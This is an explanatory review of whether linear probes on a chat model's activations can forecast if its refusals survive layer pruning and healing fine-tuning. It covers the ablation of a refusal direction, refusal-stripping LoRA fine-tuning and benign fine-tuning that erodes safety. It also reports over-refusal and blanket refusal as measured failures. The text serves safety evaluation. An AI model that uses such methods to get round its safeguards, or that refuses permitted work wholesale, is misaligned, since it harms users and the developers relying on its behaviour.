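# Can linear probes forecast whether a language model's refusals survive layer pruning and fine-tuning?

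## What is being forecast, and the concepts it needs

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with violence, crime and other harm, a behaviour researchers call refusal. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so a developer who changes those weights for an unrelated reason may change refusal too.

Saving memory and energy is one such reason. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) describes models of one to two billion parameters that run on phones, laptops and inexpensive servers, where every parameter uses both. A developer can shrink such a model by *layer pruning* (also called depth pruning), which means deleting whole layers. The smaller model needs no special software, and each deleted layer reduces the memory and computation required. The developer then fine-tunes what remains, training it further on a modest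 amount of data, to repair the damage or to fit the model for a particular job.

Will the result still refuse harmful requests? The direct way to find out is to prune, train, collect answers to a few hundred harmful prompts and grade them, and then to do it all again for every other cut under consideration. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, is far cheaper, because a single run of the prompts through the original model supplies the activations of every layer at once. *LPASS* (2025) used probes in this way to choose how many layers to cut from a detector of software vulnerabilities and to estimate how well the detector would do after fine-tuning. Refusal asks more of a model than detection does, since a chat model has to act on what it detects. A probe can forecast refusal only if three links hold:

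1. *Readability.* A probe can recover, from the activations at the point of the cut, that a request is harmful.
2. *Use.* The shortened model still turns that information into a refusal.
3. *Persistence.* The fine-tuning that follows leaves this conversion intact.

A probe on the original model measures only how well harmfulness can be decoded from the model's activations. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) distinguishes this from support for refusal, and reports that harmfulness is already decodable in base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained into chat models. A model that never learned to refuse can therefore still have a high probe score.

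Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can remove a model's refusal, according to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Even harmless training data can weaken it, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. Whether refusal persists also depends on how the model was trained to refuse. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a checkpoint that had been made safe by training against a probe. After 400 harmless conversations, its score on StrongREJECT, which is higher for more harmful answers, rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

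As of early December 2026, no published study appears to test all three links in one experiment. Dhoka and colleagues come closest. They remove layers, fine-tune and measure refusal, but train no probes. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chhabra and Khalili track the internal basis of refusal through compression, but they zero out or round off individual weights rather than removing layers, and they do not fine-tune. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) prunes in a way meant to preserve refusal, but its "probe" is a preliminary pass through the model, not a classifier.

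### Layers and the residual stream

The models in question are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the layer computes

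$$\tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Both parts add their output to the existing vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Interpretability researchers, including Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this sum the *residual stream*. Here, "activations" means values in this stream unless a source uses the term differently.

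The residual stream has the same width at every depth, so a probe of one shape fits at any layer, and a developer can delete a layer and feed its input straight to the next one. The pruned model will run, but it may not perform well, because each layer computes its contribution from the sum so far, and deleting a layer changes the input to every layer above it.

### Linear probes and AUROC

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image classifiers. They took the activations $h$ of one layer, trained a classifier of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ to predict the image's class, and blocked the probe's training from affecting the network. They likened their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. With only two classes the formula reduces to logistic regression:

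$$p = \sigma\big(w^\top x^{(\ell)} + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ define one direction in activation space. The probe measures how far the activations extend along that direction, adds an offset $b$, and converts the sum to a probability. Fitting $w$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

What a probe predicts depends on its training labels. A *harmfulness probe* predicts whether the prompt is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. A *refusal probe* predicts whether the model refuses the prompt, so its labels come from the model's own answers. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) fits a refusal probe of the logistic form above, but the compression it studies shortens the prompt and does not change the layers. The two labels are the same for a model that refuses all harmful prompts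 and no others. They differ when the model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one, and accurate forecasts matter most in those cases.

A researcher must also choose where in the prompt to take the activations. In a decoder-only transformer, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last token is the only one whose vector can depend on the entire prompt. Arditi and colleagues take activations at the tokens that a chat template inserts between the user's instruction and the answer. The logistic probes in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) make a different choice and use the outputs of attention heads in each layer.

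The data must then be split into one part for fitting the probe and another for testing it, because with several thousand coordinates and only a few hundred prompts, a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* uses 70% of the prompts for training and 30% for testing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn after fitting on the other four.

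A held-out set does not help if harmful and harmless prompts differ in some trivial way. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* contrasts malicious requests with ordinary search-style questions, and a classifier given only the words might separate them well. Azizi and colleagues draw part of their data from JailbreakBench, whose harmful and harmless halves cover matching topics. Another safeguard is a *lexical baseline*, a classifier given only the words of the prompt. On the prompts of Lee and colleagues, such a baseline already scored 0.834 to 0.846, where 0.5 is chance, so a probe score of 0.85 on them gives the developer almost no information about the model.

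Those scores are values of *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With $s$ for a probe's score, and ties counting one half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big[s(\text{harmful}) > s(\text{benign})\big]$$

for a harmful and a benign prompt drawn at random. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts the raw scores 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two benign prompts 0.2 and −1.5. Of the six possible pairs, five have the harmful prompt on top, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now subtract 3 from every score. The ranking is the same and so is the AUROC, but a monitor that raises an alarm above zero no longer catches anything.

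The example matters for a *frozen probe*, which a researcher trains on the original model and applies unchanged to a modified version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that harmfulness probes trained on base models keep a similar AUROC on two kinds of successor, even though the harmfulness direction rotates by up to 35 degrees. However, a decision threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set.

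### The refusal direction and its ablation

A probe learns its direction by fitting labels. There is a simpler recipe, which takes the difference between two averages. Arditi and colleagues ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed, for every layer $\ell$ and every template position $i$ after the instruction,

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t).$$

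This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Using a further 32 instructions of each kind, they chose the vector that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change in the model's behaviour. This vector, scaled to length one, is the *refusal direction* $\hat r$. The name can be slightly misleading, because the averages contrast harmful with harmless prompts, and refusal is used only to select among the candidates. Azizi and colleagues use a variant that contrasts the prompts a model refused with those it answered.

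*Directional ablation* removes the component of the activations that lies along this direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x.$$

For example, if $x = (2, 1)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component of $x$ along $\hat r$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Subtracting $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $x$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues apply this operation at every layer and token position, after the attention module as well as between layers, so that no later layer can put the component back. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. Researchers use this test to distinguish *readable* information, which a probe can recover, from *used* information, whose removal changes what the model does.

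Treating refusal as a single direction simplifies it somewhat. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different types of refusal have geometrically distinct directions that share a substantial component. It also finds that ablating one direction built from all the types still suppresses refusal broadly.

### Removing layers, healing and LoRA

Pruning methods look for layers that change the residual stream very little. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its *Block Influence*, one minus the average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output:

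$$BI_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t,i}\left[\frac{x_i^{(\ell)} \cdot x_i^{(\ell+1)}}{\lVert x_i^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_i^{(\ell+1)}\rVert}\right].$$

The procedure runs unlabelled text, such as books, through the model, computes each layer's score, and deletes the lowest-scoring layers until the model is small enough. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B this way lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 55.0 to 52.2.

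Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, look for a contiguous block instead. For a block of $n$ layers starting at layer $\ell$ they compute the *angular distance* between what goes in and what comes out, at the last token $T$ and averaged over many texts:

$$d(\ell, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_T^{(\ell)} \cdot x_T^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x_T^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x_T^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right).$$

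The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The method deletes the block with the smallest distance and feeds that block's input directly to the layer above it. In most models the smallest distances are among the deeper layers, and a simpler rule (delete the deepest layers but keep the very last) did nearly as well after fine-tuning had repaired the damage. Block Influence scores each layer separately, so the layers it removes may not be adjacent. Dhoka and colleagues, for example, removed layers 13 to 16 and 24 to 26 from the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This leaves two cuts, and readability has to be assessed in the stream at each one.

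Neither criterion takes refusal into account. A layer that barely changes the stream on a page from a novel may change it considerably on a request for a bomb recipe, and even a small change can matter if it lies along the refusal direction. Gromov and colleagues note that a developer may compute the distances on text from the intended task, so the developer could also compute them on harmful prompts. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for that check because pruning affects some abilities much more than others. Llama 2 70B could lose up to about half its layers before its accuracy on multiple-choice and yes/no questions collapsed, whereas any amount of pruning hurt its performance on reasoning tasks such as grade-school mathematics.

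*Healing* is a short fine-tuning run after pruning, meant to restore lost abilities by letting the remaining layers adjust to their new inputs. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of generic web text, and they suggest that developers can combine healing with training for a particular task. Whether refusals survive may then depend on this combined run, which won't train the model to refuse unless the developer includes refusals in the data.

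Most of these runs use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is scaled and added to $W$: $W' = W + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Dhoka and colleagues heal with rank-16 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. Lee and colleagues use the same rank to strip refusal out. Whether LoRA heals a model or removes its refusals depends on the training data.

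### Four measures of behaviour

The forecast has to predict the model's behaviour, which no single number describes. Four measures are in common use. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. *Harmful compliance* is the share that it actually helps with. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The *refusal gap* is the refusal rate minus over-refusal. The table gives invented values for four imaginary models.

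| Imaginary model | Refusal rate | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests and answers the rest | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.90 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Refuses nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Produces only broken text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who looked only at refusal rate or harmful compliance would prefer a model that refuses everything to one that works. The refusal gap corrects this, but it is zero for three different kinds of failure, and only one of them produces a model that would help with harmful requests.

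Blanket refusal does happen. After one course of safety training, a model that Azizi and colleagues ran at a quarter of its normal depth refused 98.3% of harmful prompts and helped with 0.9% of them, but it also refused 86.5% of harmless prompts. Removing layers can also produce broken text, so before computing a safety score, they discard any answer in which more than a quarter of the three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or in which too many words appear twice in a row.

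The table's last row also shows why harmful compliance must be measured separately from refusal. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and use a separate safety classifier to judge whether the content is harmful. Lee and colleagues also score the two separately, and found that the scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but the classifier rated it safe. Calculating harmful compliance as one minus the refusal rate would have counted all of those answers as harmful.

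Over-refusal depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Chat models seldom refuse everyday instructions, but XSTest, a common test set, includes benign prompts meant to catch exaggerated caution. Dhoka and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 51% of its benign ones before pruning. That refusal gap of 0.46 is the baseline for any forecast that the model's refusal will "survive".

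## Probes that forecast a pruned and fine-tuned code classifier

*LPASS*, which Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues published in May 2025, probes, prunes, fine-tunes and measures models, though these models detect insecure code. The results support its choice of where to prune much better than its estimate of the score after fine-tuning.

### Choosing where to cut

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and Gemma on three public collections of C and C++ functions: DiverseVul, PrimeVul and Big-Vul. BERT is an encoder with 24 layers and 335 million parameters, and it suits classification but not writing. Gemma is a decoder-only model with 18 layers and 2.5 billion parameters. Each function's label is either a type of weakness, such as an out-of-bounds write, or "none". The team kept the ten most common types in each collection, so a detector has eleven possible outputs, including "none".

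The probes predict how complicated the function is, on two established measures, rather than any of these eleven labels. *Cyclomatic complexity* counts the independent paths through a function. Code without branches has one path, and a single "if" adds another. *Halstead difficulty* reflects the variety of operands in the code. The team sorted the values into five classes for cyclomatic complexity and six for Halstead difficulty, enough to cover at least 85% of the samples. They chose these measures because a model cannot get them right by counting lines or tokens, so accurate predictions from a probe suggest that the model encodes the structure of the code.

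The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the functions through the original model and store the activations of every layer.
2. At each layer, train one probe for each complexity measure.
3. Convert the probes' results into a loss for each layer, and find the depth at which the loss stops falling.
4. Delete every layer above that depth and fine-tune what remains on the eleven labels.

Reading the loss curves evidently took some judgement. For BERT, the loss on cyclomatic complexity reached its minimum around layer 15 on all three datasets, but the curve for Halstead difficulty showed no such clear trend. Gemma's loss levelled off around layers 5 and 6, and the team cut at layer 5.

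*LPASS* calls its probes linear but describes the probe classifier as a multi-layer perceptron, which can separate classes that no linear boundary can. The perceptron's success at layer 5 therefore does not guarantee that a linear probe, as defined earlier, would succeed there.

Complexity and insecurity are closely tied in practice. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier only on 23 simple measures of a function's syntax, including cyclomatic complexity. On PrimeVul it reached an F1 of 20.3%, against 20.7% for the best of five fine-tuned language models. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of flaws that the detector finds.) They then compared how much real patches from the projects' histories changed the syntax measures with how much they changed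 the models' predictions. The changes in syntax accounted for 25% to 42% of the variation in prediction changes for three models of about 125 million parameters, and for almost none of it for two models of about seven billion. A complexity probe therefore tracks something that small detectors use, but the link is less certain for Gemma, whose size lies between the two groups.

The detectors in *LPASS* score far higher than 20%, mainly because their test is easier. In Weissberg and colleagues' data, fewer than 3% of the functions contain a flaw, and the test functions come from later commits than the training functions. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues balanced the classes and split their samples at random, so forecasts of their scores don't show how well a detector would do on future code.

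### What the cut cost

The procedure removed 8 of BERT's 24 layers and 13 of Gemma's 18. To check this choice, the team also tried removing 16 layers from BERT and 15 from Gemma. All figures in the table are percent accuracies on the eleven-way task after fine-tuning.

| Model | Dataset | All layers | *LPASS* cut | Deeper cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DiverseVul | 78.2 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| BERT | PrimeVul | 86.1 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
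| BERT | Big-Vul | 82.4 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Gemma | DiverseVul | 73.4 | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| Gemma | PrimeVul | 88.1 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| Gemma | Big-Vul | 77.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 |

The *LPASS* cut never lowered the score by more than one point. It shrank Gemma's files by 57%, and the pruned model classified a function in about a quarter of the time or less. With a second training setting, the pruned Gemma beat the full model by 2.2 points on DiverseVul and 2.7 on Big-Vul, but that gain may have little to do with pruning. The team trained Gemma with GaLore, which saves memory by compressing weight updates to a chosen rank. The full model fitted into memory only at rank 256, whereas the pruned one could train at rank 1,024, so the two models differed in rank as well as pruning. All results in the table use rank 256.

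Removing randomly chosen layers did much more damage, lowering Gemma's accuracy by at least 20 points and BERT's by 2.5 to 10. But a random selection includes early layers, on which all later layers depend, so this comparison mostly confirms that the top layers are the right ones to remove. It does not show that the probes found the right depth. The deeper cut is a better test of that. At equal rank, removing about half of the layers that *LPASS* had kept lowered accuracy by only a further 1.1 to 3.6 points, so a cut a few layers higher or lower would probably have done about as well. The probes found a safe cut, but a rule of thumb such as "drop the top third of BERT" would have found the same one.

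*LPASS* also reports a simpler F1 score for telling vulnerable functions from sound ones, which pruning changed by less than one point. This score could hardly have moved, because the data contain about ten vulnerable functions for every sound one. A detector that called everything vulnerable would have a precision of 10/11, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. The full Gemma scored 0.959 on DiverseVul even though it wrongly flagged 455 of 1,000 sound functions. A refusal rate reported without over-refusal has the same weakness.

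Keeping only 5 of 18 layers also removes a far larger share than a chat model could probably lose and still work, judging by Gromov and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 70B. A detector only has to pick one of eleven labels, which it can do with layers that could no longer produce a coherent sentence.

### One forecast worked through

The estimate rests on a simple assumption, namely that a detector's score after fine-tuning exceeds the probe's accuracy by about the same amount on every dataset. Let $A_D$ be the probe's accuracy on dataset $D$ and $F_D$ the score of the fine-tuned detector. The forecast is

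$$\hat F_D = A_D + \beta, \qquad \beta = \operatorname*{mean}_{D' \neq D}\big(F_{D'} - A_{D'}\big).$$

The offset $\beta$ comes from detectors that the developer has already fine-tuned on other datasets. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues forecast results on each of their three datasets from the other two and calculated a separate $\beta$ for each form of compression.

Take the pruned Gemma, the cyclomatic-complexity probe and the F1 score. The offsets in *LPASS* are 19 points when the target is PrimeVul, 27 when it is DiverseVul and 28 when it is Big-Vul. Each is the mean of two gaps, so the three together determine the gap for each dataset:

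$$g_{\text{Prime}} = 27 + 28 - 19 = 36, \qquad g_{\text{Diverse}} = 19 + 28 - 27 = 20, \qquad g_{\text{Big}} = 19 + 27 - 28 = 18.$$

After pruning and fine-tuning, Gemma reached an F1 of about 87 on PrimeVul. That was 36 points above the probe's accuracy, which must therefore have been about 51. A developer who had detectors for the other two datasets would have added their average gap of 19 to the probe's accuracy and forecast an F1 of 70, which is 17 points too low. *LPASS* reports an error of 16. The two errors differ slightly because of rounding and because *LPASS* computes its errors only on the weakness types that all three datasets share.

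This probe does worst on PrimeVul, but not by a wide margin. Averaged over the three datasets, the errors are between 4 and 8 points for BERT and between 9 and 17 for Gemma, depending on the probe, the score and the compression. The *LPASS* cut changed most scores by less than 3 points, and the deeper cut lowered Gemma's accuracy by at most 7 points, at the higher rank. Because the estimates for Gemma are typically off by 9 or more points, a developer cannot use them to tell which of the two cuts does less harm. The same is true for BERT, whose accuracy differs by only 1.1 to 3.6 points between the two cuts.

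### How much the probe contributes

A large error might still be tolerable if the forecast moved in the right direction whenever a change did serious damage. The team's experiment with quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, shows where such movement comes from. At 4 bits, the unpruned Gemma's F1 fell by 20, 27 and 10 points on the three datasets, or 19 on average. The average offset for the cyclomatic-complexity probe also fell by 19, from 23 to 4.

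The probe's contribution stayed the same, and the offset accounted for all of the damage, because the probes measure the original model before the developer changes it. The forecast was lower for 4-bit Gemma only because the team had already built 4-bit Gemma detectors for other datasets and seen them fail. A form of compression that nobody has tried has no offset, and one can't be calculated from the probe's accuracy alone.

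Without a probe, the simplest way for a developer to forecast F1 on a new dataset is to average the F1 scores that the same pruned model reached on the other two. The table compares the error of this forecast with the errors in *LPASS*, in points of F1 and averaged over the three datasets.

| Forecast for the pruned model | BERT | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic-complexity probe plus offset | 5 | 12 |
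| Halstead-difficulty probe plus offset | 7 | 9 |
| Average of the other two datasets, no probe | 5 | 5 to 7 |

The range for Gemma reflects the two training ranks. The comparison is rough, because the *LPASS* errors cover only the shared weakness types and seem to be averaged type by type, which makes them larger. Using the gaps recovered in the worked example removes most of that mismatch. With those gaps, the cyclomatic-complexity probe's forecast is off by about 3 points on BERT and 11 on Gemma. So the probe may help a little on BERT, but it makes the Gemma forecast worse than using no probe. This would fit the finding that small detectors depend on syntax measures and large ones do not, although two models are too few to establish it.

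A full round of probing took 54 seconds on average for BERT and 90 for Gemma, while fine-tuning took 6,072 and 5,162 seconds, so probing took about 1% to 2% as long. This comparison leaves out the time needed to estimate the offset. A developer without earlier detectors would first have to prune and fine-tune on another dataset, which would take about as much time as the forecast was meant to save.

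Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues tested two models on one family of programming languages, and they used a fixed offset because they had too few data points to fit anything more complex. They write that their results do not confirm that probes can be applied directly in other domains, including natural-language tasks. They add that choosing what the probe should predict is not straightforward.

### Earlier forecasts from probes

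Before *LPASS*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) used probes in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* to forecast how different models would score on the same task after fine-tuning. They started with five pretrained language models of 12 layers each and damaged four of them to varying degrees by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text, for a total of 25 models. At every layer, they trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb or the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, which gave 84 probe accuracies per model. They then fine-tuned every model on six classification tasks and fitted a linear regression to predict the fine-tuned scores from the probe accuracies.

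The baseline was a regression on random numbers, which can explain a good deal by chance when there are only 25 models to fit. Replacing them with three well-chosen probe accuracies reduced the error by 42% on the hardest task to forecast (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and by 81% on the easiest. The probes again needed little compute, taking two hours in total, while fine-tuning took about 30 GPU hours.

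That result depends heavily on choosing the probes well. Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 combinations of three accuracies out of 84 and reported the best for each task. Some combinations will fit 25 models well by luck, and they do not seem to have run a similar search for the random baseline. The best combination also differed from task to task, so a developer facing a new task would not know in advance which three probes to use. Without a search, using all 12 layers for one linguistic property, the reduction averaged about 40%, and in one case the probes did worse than random numbers. Even so, the study applies its probes to the damaged models themselves, which *LPASS* does not, so its forecasts can respond to damage.

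More recent forecasts use other evidence. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) applies probes to checkpoints of models still in training. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) add a description of the training data and measurements from a short trial run.

The training data are also worth considering. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a fine-tuned model so often relies on a crude cue when its activations contain a better one. Their answer involves how easily a classifier can extract each cue from the pretrained model and how much evidence the training data offer against the crude cue.

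In one of their tasks, the model must learn to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The *target feature* is that the verb agrees with its subject, which always matches the correct label. The *spurious feature* is that the noun just before the verb is singular. In most training sentences, the two features are both present or both absent, so the model could use either one to classify them. The team mixed in ungrammatical sentences that have only the spurious feature, such as "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". They varied the share of such sentences from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which the model classified almost everything correctly.

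They measured how extractable a feature is by its *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. To compute it, one trains a classifier on a first block of labels, counts the bits needed to correct its predictions on the next block, retrains on all the blocks so far, and repeats until the labels run out. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. The ratio $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$, where $s$ is the spurious feature and $t$ is the target, is high when the target is easy to extract relative to the spurious feature.

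Across 20 pairs of features, models tended to need fewer corrective examples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, the only decoder-only transformer in the set and so the most similar to today's chat models. Models learned the right rule without any corrective examples when the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, but could fail even with a large share of them when the target was much harder to extract. Lovering and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation. Their measure also takes more compute than an ordinary probe, because training its classifier updates all of the model's weights. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), reports the same tendency for reinforcement learning.

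The result carries over to safety training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse, and almost every harmful request in the data contains an alarming word while no harmless one does. Harmfulness is the target feature and the alarming word is the spurious one. If the word is much easier to extract than harmfulness, the model will probably learn to refuse questions about how to kill a stalled computer process, unless the data include enough such questions with helpful answers. Before training, the developer could check for this risk by using a probe to compare how easily the two features can be extracted.

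### What fine-tuning gives the model reason to keep

In all of these studies, the fine-tuning rewards the model for using what the probe measures. *LPASS* probes for complexity and then trains the model on a task in which complexity helps. Lovering and colleagues probe for agreement and then train on grammaticality. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) argues that a probe should measure how well a representation prepares a model to learn a given task. A probe of this kind forecasts what training could recover. If pruning has broken the connection between a feature and the model's output, training on the labels will rebuild it, and will do so faster if the feature is easy to extract.

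Refusal is usually in a different position. A developer who prunes a chat model and then fine-tunes it on, say, customer-service conversations is minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of conversations, $x$ a customer's message, $y$ the desired reply and $\theta$ the model's weights. If $D$ contains no harmful requests, $L$ does not depend on what the model does with them. Two models that assign the same probabilities to the replies in $D$ have the same loss, even if one refuses every request for a bomb recipe and the other answers them all. Training has no reason to prefer the model that refuses. If pruning has cut the path from harmfulness to refusal, nothing in the loss will repair it, and if the path has survived, nothing will protect it.

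Refusal will not necessarily disappear. Of the two checkpoints compared earlier, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct kept its refusals through harmless fine-tuning, and the one trained against a probe lost them. The outcome depends on how far the new task moves the weights that refusal relies on, which a probe on the original model does not measure. An *LPASS*-style offset would not help much either, because one learned from the ordinary Llama would be badly wrong for the other checkpoint unless their probe scores happened to differ by the right amount.

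If the developer includes refusals in the data used for healing, the loss does reward the use of harmfulness, and the reasoning behind *LPASS* applies again. A low probe score is still more informative than a high one. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if the model does not already make the needed feature extractable enough, so a low score at the cut is a reason to expect trouble, while a high score shows only that the feature is available for training to use.

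In code security too, a model without such training can encode information that its answers don't reflect. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* uses open-weight models as code reviewers and fits one linear probe per model to pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions. The probe recovers a security signal that the same model misses when simply asked. This gap does not arise in *LPASS*, because it trains every detector to give the right answer. A pruned chat model fine-tuned only on customer service has had no such training, and its harmfulness probe could score just as well while the model complied with harmful requests.

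## Experiments that separate readable information from used information

A model can encode that a request is harmful and still comply with it. Researchers who probed language models for grammar found the same difference between what a model encodes and what it uses years earlier, and most of the tests for it come from their work. Barez and colleagues list three ways high probe accuracy can mislead. The probe may have found something that only correlates with the property, later layers may never use the property, or the probe may be flexible enough to find patterns in noise.

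### How much of the score comes from the probe

Excess flexibility is the easiest of these faults to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech. The probe had to assign one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun", to each word in a sentence. To see how much a probe can learn by rote, they also built a *control task*. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. ELMo cannot have encoded these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which vectors belong to which word. They call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

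$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multi-layer perceptron with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The perceptron could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so we can infer little about ELMo from its accuracy on the real tags. Reducing it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

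Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A developer who uses probes to choose a depth, as *LPASS* does with perceptrons, could therefore choose a different one depending on whether they compare accuracy or selectivity.

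High selectivity rules out that the probe merely memorized the labels, but it does not show that the model uses the property. To adapt the method to harmfulness, the random labels would have to be assigned by something that recurs across prompts, such as the topic or the main verb, because a random label on a prompt that occurs only once would not help the probe predict labels for the test prompts.

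Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea. They call the choice between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy". For them, probing estimates the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the representation. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no reason to limit the perceptron's capacity.

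Their argument also implies that the activations cannot contain more information about the property than the sentence does, because the model computes them from the sentence. Finding harmfulness information in layer 10 with a probe is therefore unsurprising, since the prompt already contained it. A forecast about pruning depends on how easily the remaining layers can extract that information, which is a reason to prefer a simple probe after all.

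Pimentel and colleagues also propose subtracting the information that a word's identity alone provides. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors are more informative than word identity in only 5 of 11 languages. A lexical baseline serves the same purpose for a harmfulness probe.

### Information that a model encodes without needing it

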